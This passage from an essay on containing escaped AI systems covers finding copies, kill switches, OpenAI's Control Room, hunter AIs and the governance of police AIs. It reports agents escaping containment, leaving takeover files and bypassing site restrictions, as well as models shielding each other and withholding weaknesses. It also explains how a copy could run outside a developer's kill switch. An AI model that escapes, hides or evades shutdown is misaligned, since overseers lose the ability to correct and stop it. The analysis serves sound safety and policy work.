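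This calculation assumes that investigators find or miss each copy independently. But one discovery might expose the whole group if all the copies communicated through the same service, and investigators could miss every copy if they all used a hiding place nobody had thought of. Investigators would also have to decide whether to shut down each copy as they found it, which limits the damage but may warn the rest, or wait and act against all of them together.

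Well-behaved AIs could search many systems at once and share descriptions of what they found. A cloud company could let them search its own machines, subject to its contracts and privacy law, but it couldn't authorise a search of a competitor's. Searches of anyone else's machines would face the legal limits on defenders. The search would therefore work best if the renegade depended on a few large hosting companies, and worst if it had spread across machines belonging to thousands of small owners in countries that wouldn't cooperate.

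### Who can order a shutdown

After finding the copies, defenders can disconnect the computers running them, cancel the passwords and keys the AI was using, and freeze its money. Different people control each of these. A cloud company can disconnect a rented server and a bank can freeze an account, but if only one acts, the renegade may be able to replace what it lost. AIs could coordinate the requests and prepare them in minutes, and people with the necessary authority would approve them.

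US politicians have disagreed about who should decide when to shut down a dangerous AI system. After the July break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security secretary order such a system to be slowed or shut down. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy proposed a rival bill that would leave the decision with AI companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it worked.

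Giving a government the power to order a shutdown would help if a company could stop an AI but refused to, but not if the company no longer knew where the AI was. Even a model that hasn't escaped may be hard to stop everywhere. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world, designed to keep working if any one site fails, and that the developer may not control them all.

### Repairing the damage

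After the known copies are shut down, the computers they broke into still need repair. Owners have to replace stolen credentials, restore altered software and fix the weakness that let the renegade in. They also have to look for anything it left behind. OpenAI's July agents, for example, left files that let later agents take over research computers. Well-behaved AIs could check far more code than people have time to read. Using models unrelated to the renegade would be sensible, because a closely related model might overlook the same things.

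Nobody could be certain that the renegade was gone. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a copy has survived, and that their monitoring would have an 80% chance of detecting one within a month. After a month without any sign of one, the chance that a copy remains falls to about 17%. If monitoring had only a 20% chance of detecting it, the chance would fall only to about 44%. Investigators therefore need good detection to judge when they can safely stop looking, as well as to find the renegade in the first place.

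### Shutting down electronics or the internet

All this depends on defenders having time to work through the steps. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do without that time. He imagined an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without people to maintain its machines, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked only at technical measures that might have worldwide reach and that the United States could take alone at short notice.

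The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits and can destroy them. At its strongest, the pulse could produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field's strength tenfold, and large computing centres may be well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people would certainly need and the AI might need too.

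Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would produce a field of at least 75% of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would need gaps between them to let the atmosphere recover. Targeting only data centres would take fewer, but other nuclear powers might mistake any such attack for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own weapons.

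Vermeer considers the effect on electronics highly uncertain, and says people could probably find out only by trying it. The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to threaten people more than it hurt their ability to fight back. A renegade with shielded robots or good backups might recover before people did. He concludes that the attack is a highly unattractive option except in the most extreme circumstances.

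Another option is to shut down the internet. Governments could try to interfere with the protocols that direct traffic between networks, disrupt the domain name system (which translates website names into numerical addresses), or physically disconnect important equipment. This could slow the renegade's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together, but it would also severely disrupt services people depend on. Vermeer thinks a shutdown would be extremely difficult to carry out and unlikely to work completely, because the internet has so many alternative routes and no single owner.

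Even a complete shutdown wouldn't switch off copies that were already running. They could continue with whatever data and equipment they had, while defenders would lose their usual means of sharing information about them. A short shutdown could be useful if defenders already knew where most of the copies were and needed to stop them from spreading. If defenders still had to find the copies, a shutdown might do more harm than good.

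### Sending an AI after the renegade

The remaining option in Vermeer's paper is to send specialised AI after the renegade, which is the closest of the three to what optimists such as LeCun have in mind. This could be "digital vermin" that spread through computer networks and compete with the renegade for computing power, or a "hunter/killer AI" that looks for the renegade and destroys it. Vermeer calls this option more targeted than the other two, but speculative. He warns that people might lose control of the specialised AI or that it might have unintended effects, and he doubts that anyone can know whether it would work against a sophisticated renegade.

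Digital vermin would have the easier job because they could use up the renegade's computing power without recognising it. But they would also take computing power from everyone else on the same machines. If vermin occupied half the capacity of every infected data centre, a hospital using one of them would lose as much as the renegade. The renegade could also move to better-protected computers, leaving the vermin to slow down people who had nothing to do with it.

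A partial precedent is Welchia, a computer worm that somebody released in August 2003. It removed a harmful worm called Blaster and then tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both worms used. Welchia generated so much traffic looking for more computers that it disrupted networks, including the system the US State Department used to check visa applicants. A modern AI might be much more careful than such a simple program. But Welchia caused this damage even though its author apparently meant to help, and the owners of the infected computers had not agreed to any of it.

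A hunter can do less damage than vermin if it correctly identifies its target. It would have to be extremely accurate, because nearly all the computers it searched would be clean. In a search of 10 million servers, 1,000 of them running the renegade, a hunter that recognised 99% of the infected servers and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would flag 990 infected servers and about 10,000 clean ones. If it shut down every server it flagged, it would shut down about ten clean servers for every infected one.

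A second check, by people or by a different AI, could remove most of these mistakes but would take time. The hunter also has to remove copies faster than the renegade makes new ones. The table assumes that the renegade starts with 1,000 copies, that the number of copies doubles every week, and that the hunter then removes a fixed share.

| Share of copies removed each week | Copies left after four weeks |
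|---|---|
| 40% | 2,074 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 410 |
| 90% | about 2 |

The hunter succeeds only if it removes more than half of the renegade's copies each week. If the renegade doubled every day, the hunter would have to remove more than half every day. The renegade's growth would slow as it ran out of suitable computers, which would help the hunter. But the last few copies would probably be the best hidden, so the hunter's success rate might fall when few were left.

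A hunter AI free to pursue a renegade anywhere would need many of the renegade's abilities. It would have to break into computers without permission, copy itself to new ones and resist the renegade's attempts to remove it. If the hunter's goals were slightly wrong, it could become a second renegade. The original renegade might also capture the hunter and use it against people. An AI weak enough to be completely safe might be too weak to catch a renegade, though a narrow tool that could recognise and disable only one model would be less dangerous than a general-purpose superintelligence.

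If an AI used to find the renegade is another copy of the same model, it might predict the renegade's behaviour especially well. But it might also share the renegade's goals, or be reluctant to shut it down, like the models that protected each other in experiments.

Many of these dangers come from giving one AI access to everybody's computers. It would be safer for each large owner to run a separate defensive AI, confined to that owner's computers. These AIs could share descriptions of the renegade, and each could shut down any copies it found on its owner's computers. None would need to break into anything, and a fault in one wouldn't give it control of other owners' computers. This would miss copies on computers whose owners didn't take part, but a renegade that needed scarce and expensive chips would have fewer places to hide than an ordinary computer virus.

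This arrangement would have to be ready before an escape. Vermeer likewise concludes that governments need to coordinate and plan in advance, because existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He considers preventing that situation even more important. His pessimism applies to an extreme case, though. He excluded local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which might be enough against a smaller renegade. He also excluded efforts to deter or persuade an AI, but thinks that these and local measures are probably both critical to a complete strategy.

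### The switch OpenAI has built

OpenAI already uses AIs for something like hunting, but within its own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company handles its most capable models from training to release. It trains them without internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test this isolation by trying to reach the internet or get past other barriers, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The company can then fix any weakness they find before another model uses it.

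AIs that test a company's machines for ways a renegade could escape don't chase one that has already left. They work with the owner's permission, and the company knows which machines to test and can stop the test. Anything hunting a renegade on the open internet would lack these advantages. But even the strongest models used for testing might all miss the same weakness, or find one and not report it.

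OpenAI can stop a model with *Control Room*, a central system that tracks work by models across its research computers. The model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs a model has to check that a job still has permission before the model can continue it. When OpenAI orders a halt, Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the software refuses its next request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because the software briefly stores earlier permissions.

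The system has two sensible features. The check takes place in the software that runs the model, so researchers don't have to build an off-switch into each of their own programs. And if Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, that software refuses permission by default, so an AI couldn't keep running just by disabling the switch. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all research with OpenAI's most capable models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research.

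But the switch works only where OpenAI's software checks for permission. If an AI copied its weights to somebody else's computer and ran them with different software, that software would never contact Control Room, so an order from OpenAI to halt would not affect the copy. The switch could still stop an escape in progress, and it could stop the original model from helping its copies.

A fast switch also depends on somebody deciding to use it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours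 after the alert. If somebody had ordered a 35-second halt as soon as the alert was acknowledged, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours, and an instant halt would have saved only another 35 seconds.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and, according to 日本時事新聞, added blocks in two independent layers. It can also now monitor all output from its most advanced models in research and stop a job automatically if one reaches the internet. These measures make an escape less likely, but they don't make an escaped AI much easier to find.

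*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that detecting a loss of control is the more general problem. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but detection has not kept pace with what AIs can do, and people can't contain or control what they can't see. Outside the companies, detection and notification can be much slower than in OpenAI's September incident. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. A renegade that had already left its developer's machines could do a great deal in three months.

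## What policing by AIs would do to human control

Well-behaved AIs could find an escaped renegade much sooner if people let them watch more computers and act without waiting for permission. But they would then have many of the powers that make people fear renegades.

### Police AIs need a renegade's powers

If a renegade's copies double every hour, a police AI that has to wait six hours for a judge to approve a shutdown will face 64 times as many copies as when it asked. People would be under pressure to let the police AI act first and explain later. It would also need access to many computers, because nobody can know in advance where a renegade will go. And it would have to be hard for a renegade to switch off, which could make it hard for people to switch off too.

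Engineers usually try to avoid giving one part of a dangerous system as much power as a police AI might need. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends the principle of least privilege, which gives each agent only the permissions its task requires, and separation of duties, which prevents any agent from controlling the system alone. Least privilege offers little protection against a police AI, because its task may require access to almost anything. Separation of duties is easier to keep. One AI could look for renegades, another check the evidence and a third disconnect the machines, though every extra step takes time.

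In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks uses an example from war to show how rivalry erodes such limits. Commanders think that giving their AIs more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but they are certain to lose the war if the enemy grants more autonomy and they don't. Assuming they would win if they kept control, they should grant the autonomy unless losing control would be more than ten times as bad as losing the war. A police chief facing a fast renegade AI would be in much the same position.

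Human hesitation has sometimes prevented a disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American ships were dropping small depth charges to force it to the surface, and its crew, out of radio contact, didn't know whether war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. On any other submarine in the area, their agreement would have been enough, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Automated forces could escalate a fight before a person had time to object.

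### Safety and autonomy

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that making powerful AI safe may cost people some of their freedom. People do terrible things to each other and to other animals, so a much more powerful AI that behaved no better would be very dangerous. For our own safety, we should want AIs to be more ethical than we are. But such AIs might stop us from doing things we now take for granted, such as favouring our own group over strangers. Price and Vold call this the destination problem, because it would remain even if people gave AIs the right values.

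Price and Vold don't think every loss of freedom is bad. People are better off without the freedom to keep slaves or put children to work in factories. An AI that allocated a health service's resources might treat patients more fairly, though it would take some discretion away from senior doctors. They worry more about AIs that limit people's choices so skilfully that nobody notices, and they ask whether we want "a life in a well-curated moral zoo".

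A police AI could have a much narrower job than this if it only stopped other AIs. But people build AIs and give them instructions, so preventing renegades could mean policing people too. Byrnes made a similar point about laboratories that haven't yet done any harm. The earlier a police AI has to intervene, the more it would restrict people's freedom. Shutting down escaped systems would restrict most people very little, but stopping anybody from building a dangerous system might require monitoring what researchers and hobbyists do on their own computers.

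### A coalition of AIs as ruler

Hendrycks proposes that cooperative AIs form a coalition to restrain selfish ones. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence.

Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. People can resist such a ruler because weaker members of a group can join forces and weapons let a small person defeat a large one. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks thinks a similar alliance of AIs, with human help, may be the best protection against an AI that is already malicious. He wants developers to build ways for AIs to cooperate openly before anyone needs them, since it is hard to add safety to a technology later.

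Hendrycks also explains how the coalition could fail. It works only while no AI is stronger than all the others combined, and power is often very unequal. Perhaps nobody will find a weapon that lets weak AIs defeat a strong one. The AIs might also collude against people, so he thinks they must stay dependent on us, although he doubts we would have much to offer them.

His example of a lasting but unequal partnership is coral and the algae that live inside it. The algae pass on up to 90% of the organic material they produce and receive shelter and nutrients in return. Developers might create a similar dependence by designing AIs that work properly only if people are doing well. But AIs that got around this requirement would be more efficient, so competition would favour them.

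Even a loyal coalition could turn into a singleton. If it can defeat any renegade, it can probably defeat anyone else, including the governments that set it up. It could become a singleton without rebelling, just by having the final say on which AIs were renegades. If it could call any AI that opposed it a renegade, each decision would leave fewer rivals able to challenge the next.

The coalition's members could also merge by adopting a single shared goal, a possibility that Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses. This would prevent fights within the coalition, but no independent member would remain to notice if the shared goal was bad.

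### Who would command the police

Even if police AIs remain under human control, society might lose control of whoever commands them. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that we will need AI to protect us from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Auditors will need AI to detect fraud by AIs, and every country's armed forces will need it to resist everyone else's.

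This dependence is less dangerous if several companies sell AIs of similar strength, as they do now. But Cotra points out that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. A four-month lead now equals about five points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but it would equal about 47 if progress were ten times faster.

Governments might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Cotra writes that if the company had trained the AI to obey the chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the entire US government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

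Cotra is interested in two legal remedies. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that others don't fall too far behind. The other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly training in a different loyalty. An outside body would have to check that companies complied.

Forced sales could be dangerous if the strongest internal models are as hard to control as some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic fear. Training models to obey the law would protect governments from companies. It would do less to protect citizens from governments, because a government with loyal police AIs might be able to change the law as it liked.

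### Companies that nobody can stop

Police AIs need an offender to pursue. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how humanity could die out even if there is no offender. His story begins with software that helps managers run their companies.

1. The software becomes good enough to do the managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
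2. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and other industries trade mostly with each other. Together they can make almost anything without outside help, and Critch calls this network the production web.
3. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records that would help them understand what the companies are doing.
4. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. It is then hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law mostly asks whether consumers are worse off.
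5. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then, people depend on them for basic needs, and their facilities are well defended.
6. Production uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

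Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. They will get there no matter who is in front, and anyone who wanders off will catch up. If a police AI shut down one company in the production web, a competitor could take over its business.

Critics objected that the AIs in this story must be misaligned in the ordinary way. An AI that served its shareholders would tell them where things were heading, and would spend the company's wealth on food and clean water if the shareholders needed it. Keeping people alive would cost such a rich economy very little.

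Critch answered that competition could get in the way. At first, a company's board might meet regularly to correct its AI chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but they fail to agree. Small errors also add up, since an AI that went against its board's wishes in one decision out of 10,000 would do so about 100 times in a million.

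This explains why boards might lose track of what their companies were doing, but less well why profits would stop reaching shareholders, which seems to require AIs whose goals have moved far from their owners'. The story is most convincing if alignment is good enough to prevent open rebellion but wouldn't last for years without correction. Police AIs might still be useful then, because they could enforce an agreement to slow down if people managed to make one.

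### States that no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe similar changes in the economy, culture and government. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work to function. AI could remove that need, and the effects would be especially serious for the state.

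States need tax revenue from their citizens, so they have a reason to educate people and give them some say in government. If AIs did most of the work, most of the revenue would come from AI companies' profits instead. If taxes on people's earnings provided 80% of a state's revenue, a strike that halved earnings would cost the state 40% of its revenue, but if those taxes provided only 5%, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to states that rely on oil income, which depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

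A state needs people to enforce its orders, and police officers and soldiers can refuse. They might also overthrow a government that does too much harm to the population they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. AI police and soldiers would weaken both restraints, and could predict protests and break them up before they grew. People might still vote, but the government would have much less to lose by ignoring them or taking away their rights.

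A force of AIs that could find and disable a renegade AI anywhere would have much of the power that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A government might build such a force for a good reason, perhaps after a real attack, and thereby remove one of the last restraints on itself.

Using one institution to correct another could also backfire. For example, the state might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve an economic problem but make a political one worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

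Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out conflict. They describe many changes that reinforce each other but none that counteract them, as if societies would move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI arrived.

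Jedlička is probably right that the change wouldn't be smooth. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people might fail to stop it. They expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. Opposition has the best chance early on, while a strike is still expensive for the state and soldiers can still refuse to fire. If people waited until AIs had replaced both workers and soldiers, they might have no means of resisting even if they were united.

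### Rivalry between AIs

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, David Brin proposes rewarding AIs for exposing each other, because they will soon be too fast for people to follow. He would avoid relying on any single police force. He argues that powerful people have only ever been restrained by having to compete with each other under rules that limit cheating, as lawyers do in court and companies do in markets.

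Brin thinks people usually imagine AI as a few systems run by large organisations, countless copies spreading everywhere, or a single all-powerful machine. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He instead wants AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, so that each has rivals able to hold it to account.

Every powerful AI would have a registered name and keep a "soul kernel", a core that proves its identity, in the memory of one computer. The AI could work anywhere, but customers and other AIs could check its kernel. Brin prefers this to a purely digital identity, which a clever AI might learn to fake. People and AIs could refuse to do business with an AI that had no kernel, and this boycott could spread faster than any new regulation. Weaker AIs would need a registered one to vouch for them. An AI that stopped wrongdoing by others could earn memory, processing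 power or physical resources.

These rewards could destroy the equality that the plan depends on. If they let one of ten equal AIs grow 10% a month relative to each of the others, it would be stronger than the other nine combined after two years. Rewards that expired would be safer. The AIs must also differ enough to notice each other's faults, and Brin calls for diverse designs and minds in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*.

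Brin's plan could succeed even if people were no longer useful as workers. But somebody has to decide what counts as wrongdoing and hand out the rewards, and Brin deliberately leaves the design of the courts open. If people lost control of the rewards and of the computers that held the AIs' kernels, the AIs might hold each other to their own standards. People would therefore have to keep the power to take away an AI's rewards or the computer that holds its kernel.

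### One law for people and AIs

Robin Hanson's argument requires less of people. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks what you would look for if you had to move to another country. You would want to prosper without fearing theft or violence, and you probably wouldn't choose a country because its people were stupid and sickly. Hanson thinks that, as long as AIs are roughly as capable as people, we should similarly want capable, law-abiding ones that we can trade with.

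Once AIs are far more capable than people, people will be more like retirees living abroad. They will have few skills to sell, but they can live comfortably off their property as long as the AIs respect it. Hanson expects this to last if the AIs keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves.

He doesn't explain in detail why the AIs wouldn't make an exception for people. The researcher Katja Grace offers a reason in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a commitment by a large majority to side with anyone whom others try to dominate. An AI that wanted to rob people would have to persuade a majority to join it, and any AI it approached might report it.

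A successful robbery would also set a precedent that endangers the robbers. If 51 of 100 equally powerful AIs robbed the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then rob the remaining 25. An AI that joined the first robbery would have only about an even chance of being on the winning side of the second, so it might do better to leave the law in place.

Grace thinks this protection would be weaker if a few AIs held most of the power. If three of them had 52% of it, only those three would have to agree, rather than 51 AIs. It would also be weaker if an obvious line separated the victims from everyone else, because each AI could then expect the others to join in and would have less reason to fear being next. The line between people and AIs is very obvious. Grace would blur it by having many kinds of AI and mixtures of human and machine, and would avoid separate laws for people and AIs.

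Her advice conflicts with that of Hendrycks, who recommends not giving AIs rights for the next several decades so that people can keep control of how AIs develop. Her advice gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights, which Salib also defended in episode 44 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025).

The evidence from human societies is mixed. Grace thinks the law usually protects even hated minorities to some extent, though she says she hasn't studied this extensively. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have also used the law to discriminate against people and seize their property.

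If Hanson is right, people can be safe without being useful or armed, as long as they own property and the AIs depend on laws that they can't easily change only for people. But retirees who move to another country don't usually govern it, and the law could likewise keep people safe and comfortable while AIs made all the important decisions. Hanson's argument therefore answers the fear of being robbed or killed better than the fear of losing control.

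### Dividing the power to police

Constitutions are meant to control the government as well as the governed. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* takes the US Constitution as a model for a world with many AIs. The framers didn't count on rulers having the right values, so they gave officials limited powers and set institutions against each other, accepting a slower government to avoid tyranny. *Welcome New Players* similarly proposes relying on many specialised AIs that hold each other in check, instead of trying to build one AI with ideal goals.

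For police AIs, this could mean that one company's AI detects a suspected renegade, another company's AI checks the evidence, and a court decides whether to delete the suspect AI. These steps would take time, so the police AIs could be allowed to disconnect a computer immediately for 24 hours, but need a judge's approval to keep it disconnected for longer. If they made a mistake, an innocent owner would lose the use of the computer for a day. The law would also have to limit how many computers the police AIs could disconnect at once, because a day without communications might be long enough for a coup.

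Such a system works only if every AI and every company stays small compared with the rest. The Foresight Institute accepts that voluntary cooperation could break down if one of them grew nearly as big as the rest of the world combined. Cotra's fast-moving company would therefore threaten any constitution, however well it divided the powers of the police.

A court order also has little effect unless the police AI obeys it or somebody can force it to. Human governments depend on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can all refuse to help a ruler who ignores the courts. If AIs replaced them, people would need another way to enforce court orders, such as control of the electricity supply to the police AIs' data centres. The Foresight Institute suggests that strengthening people, perhaps with AI and new biotechnology, may be a more robust long-term strategy than weakening AIs. People could still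 live safely under such a constitution after losing their value as workers, but they would have to keep a way to switch off the police AIs.
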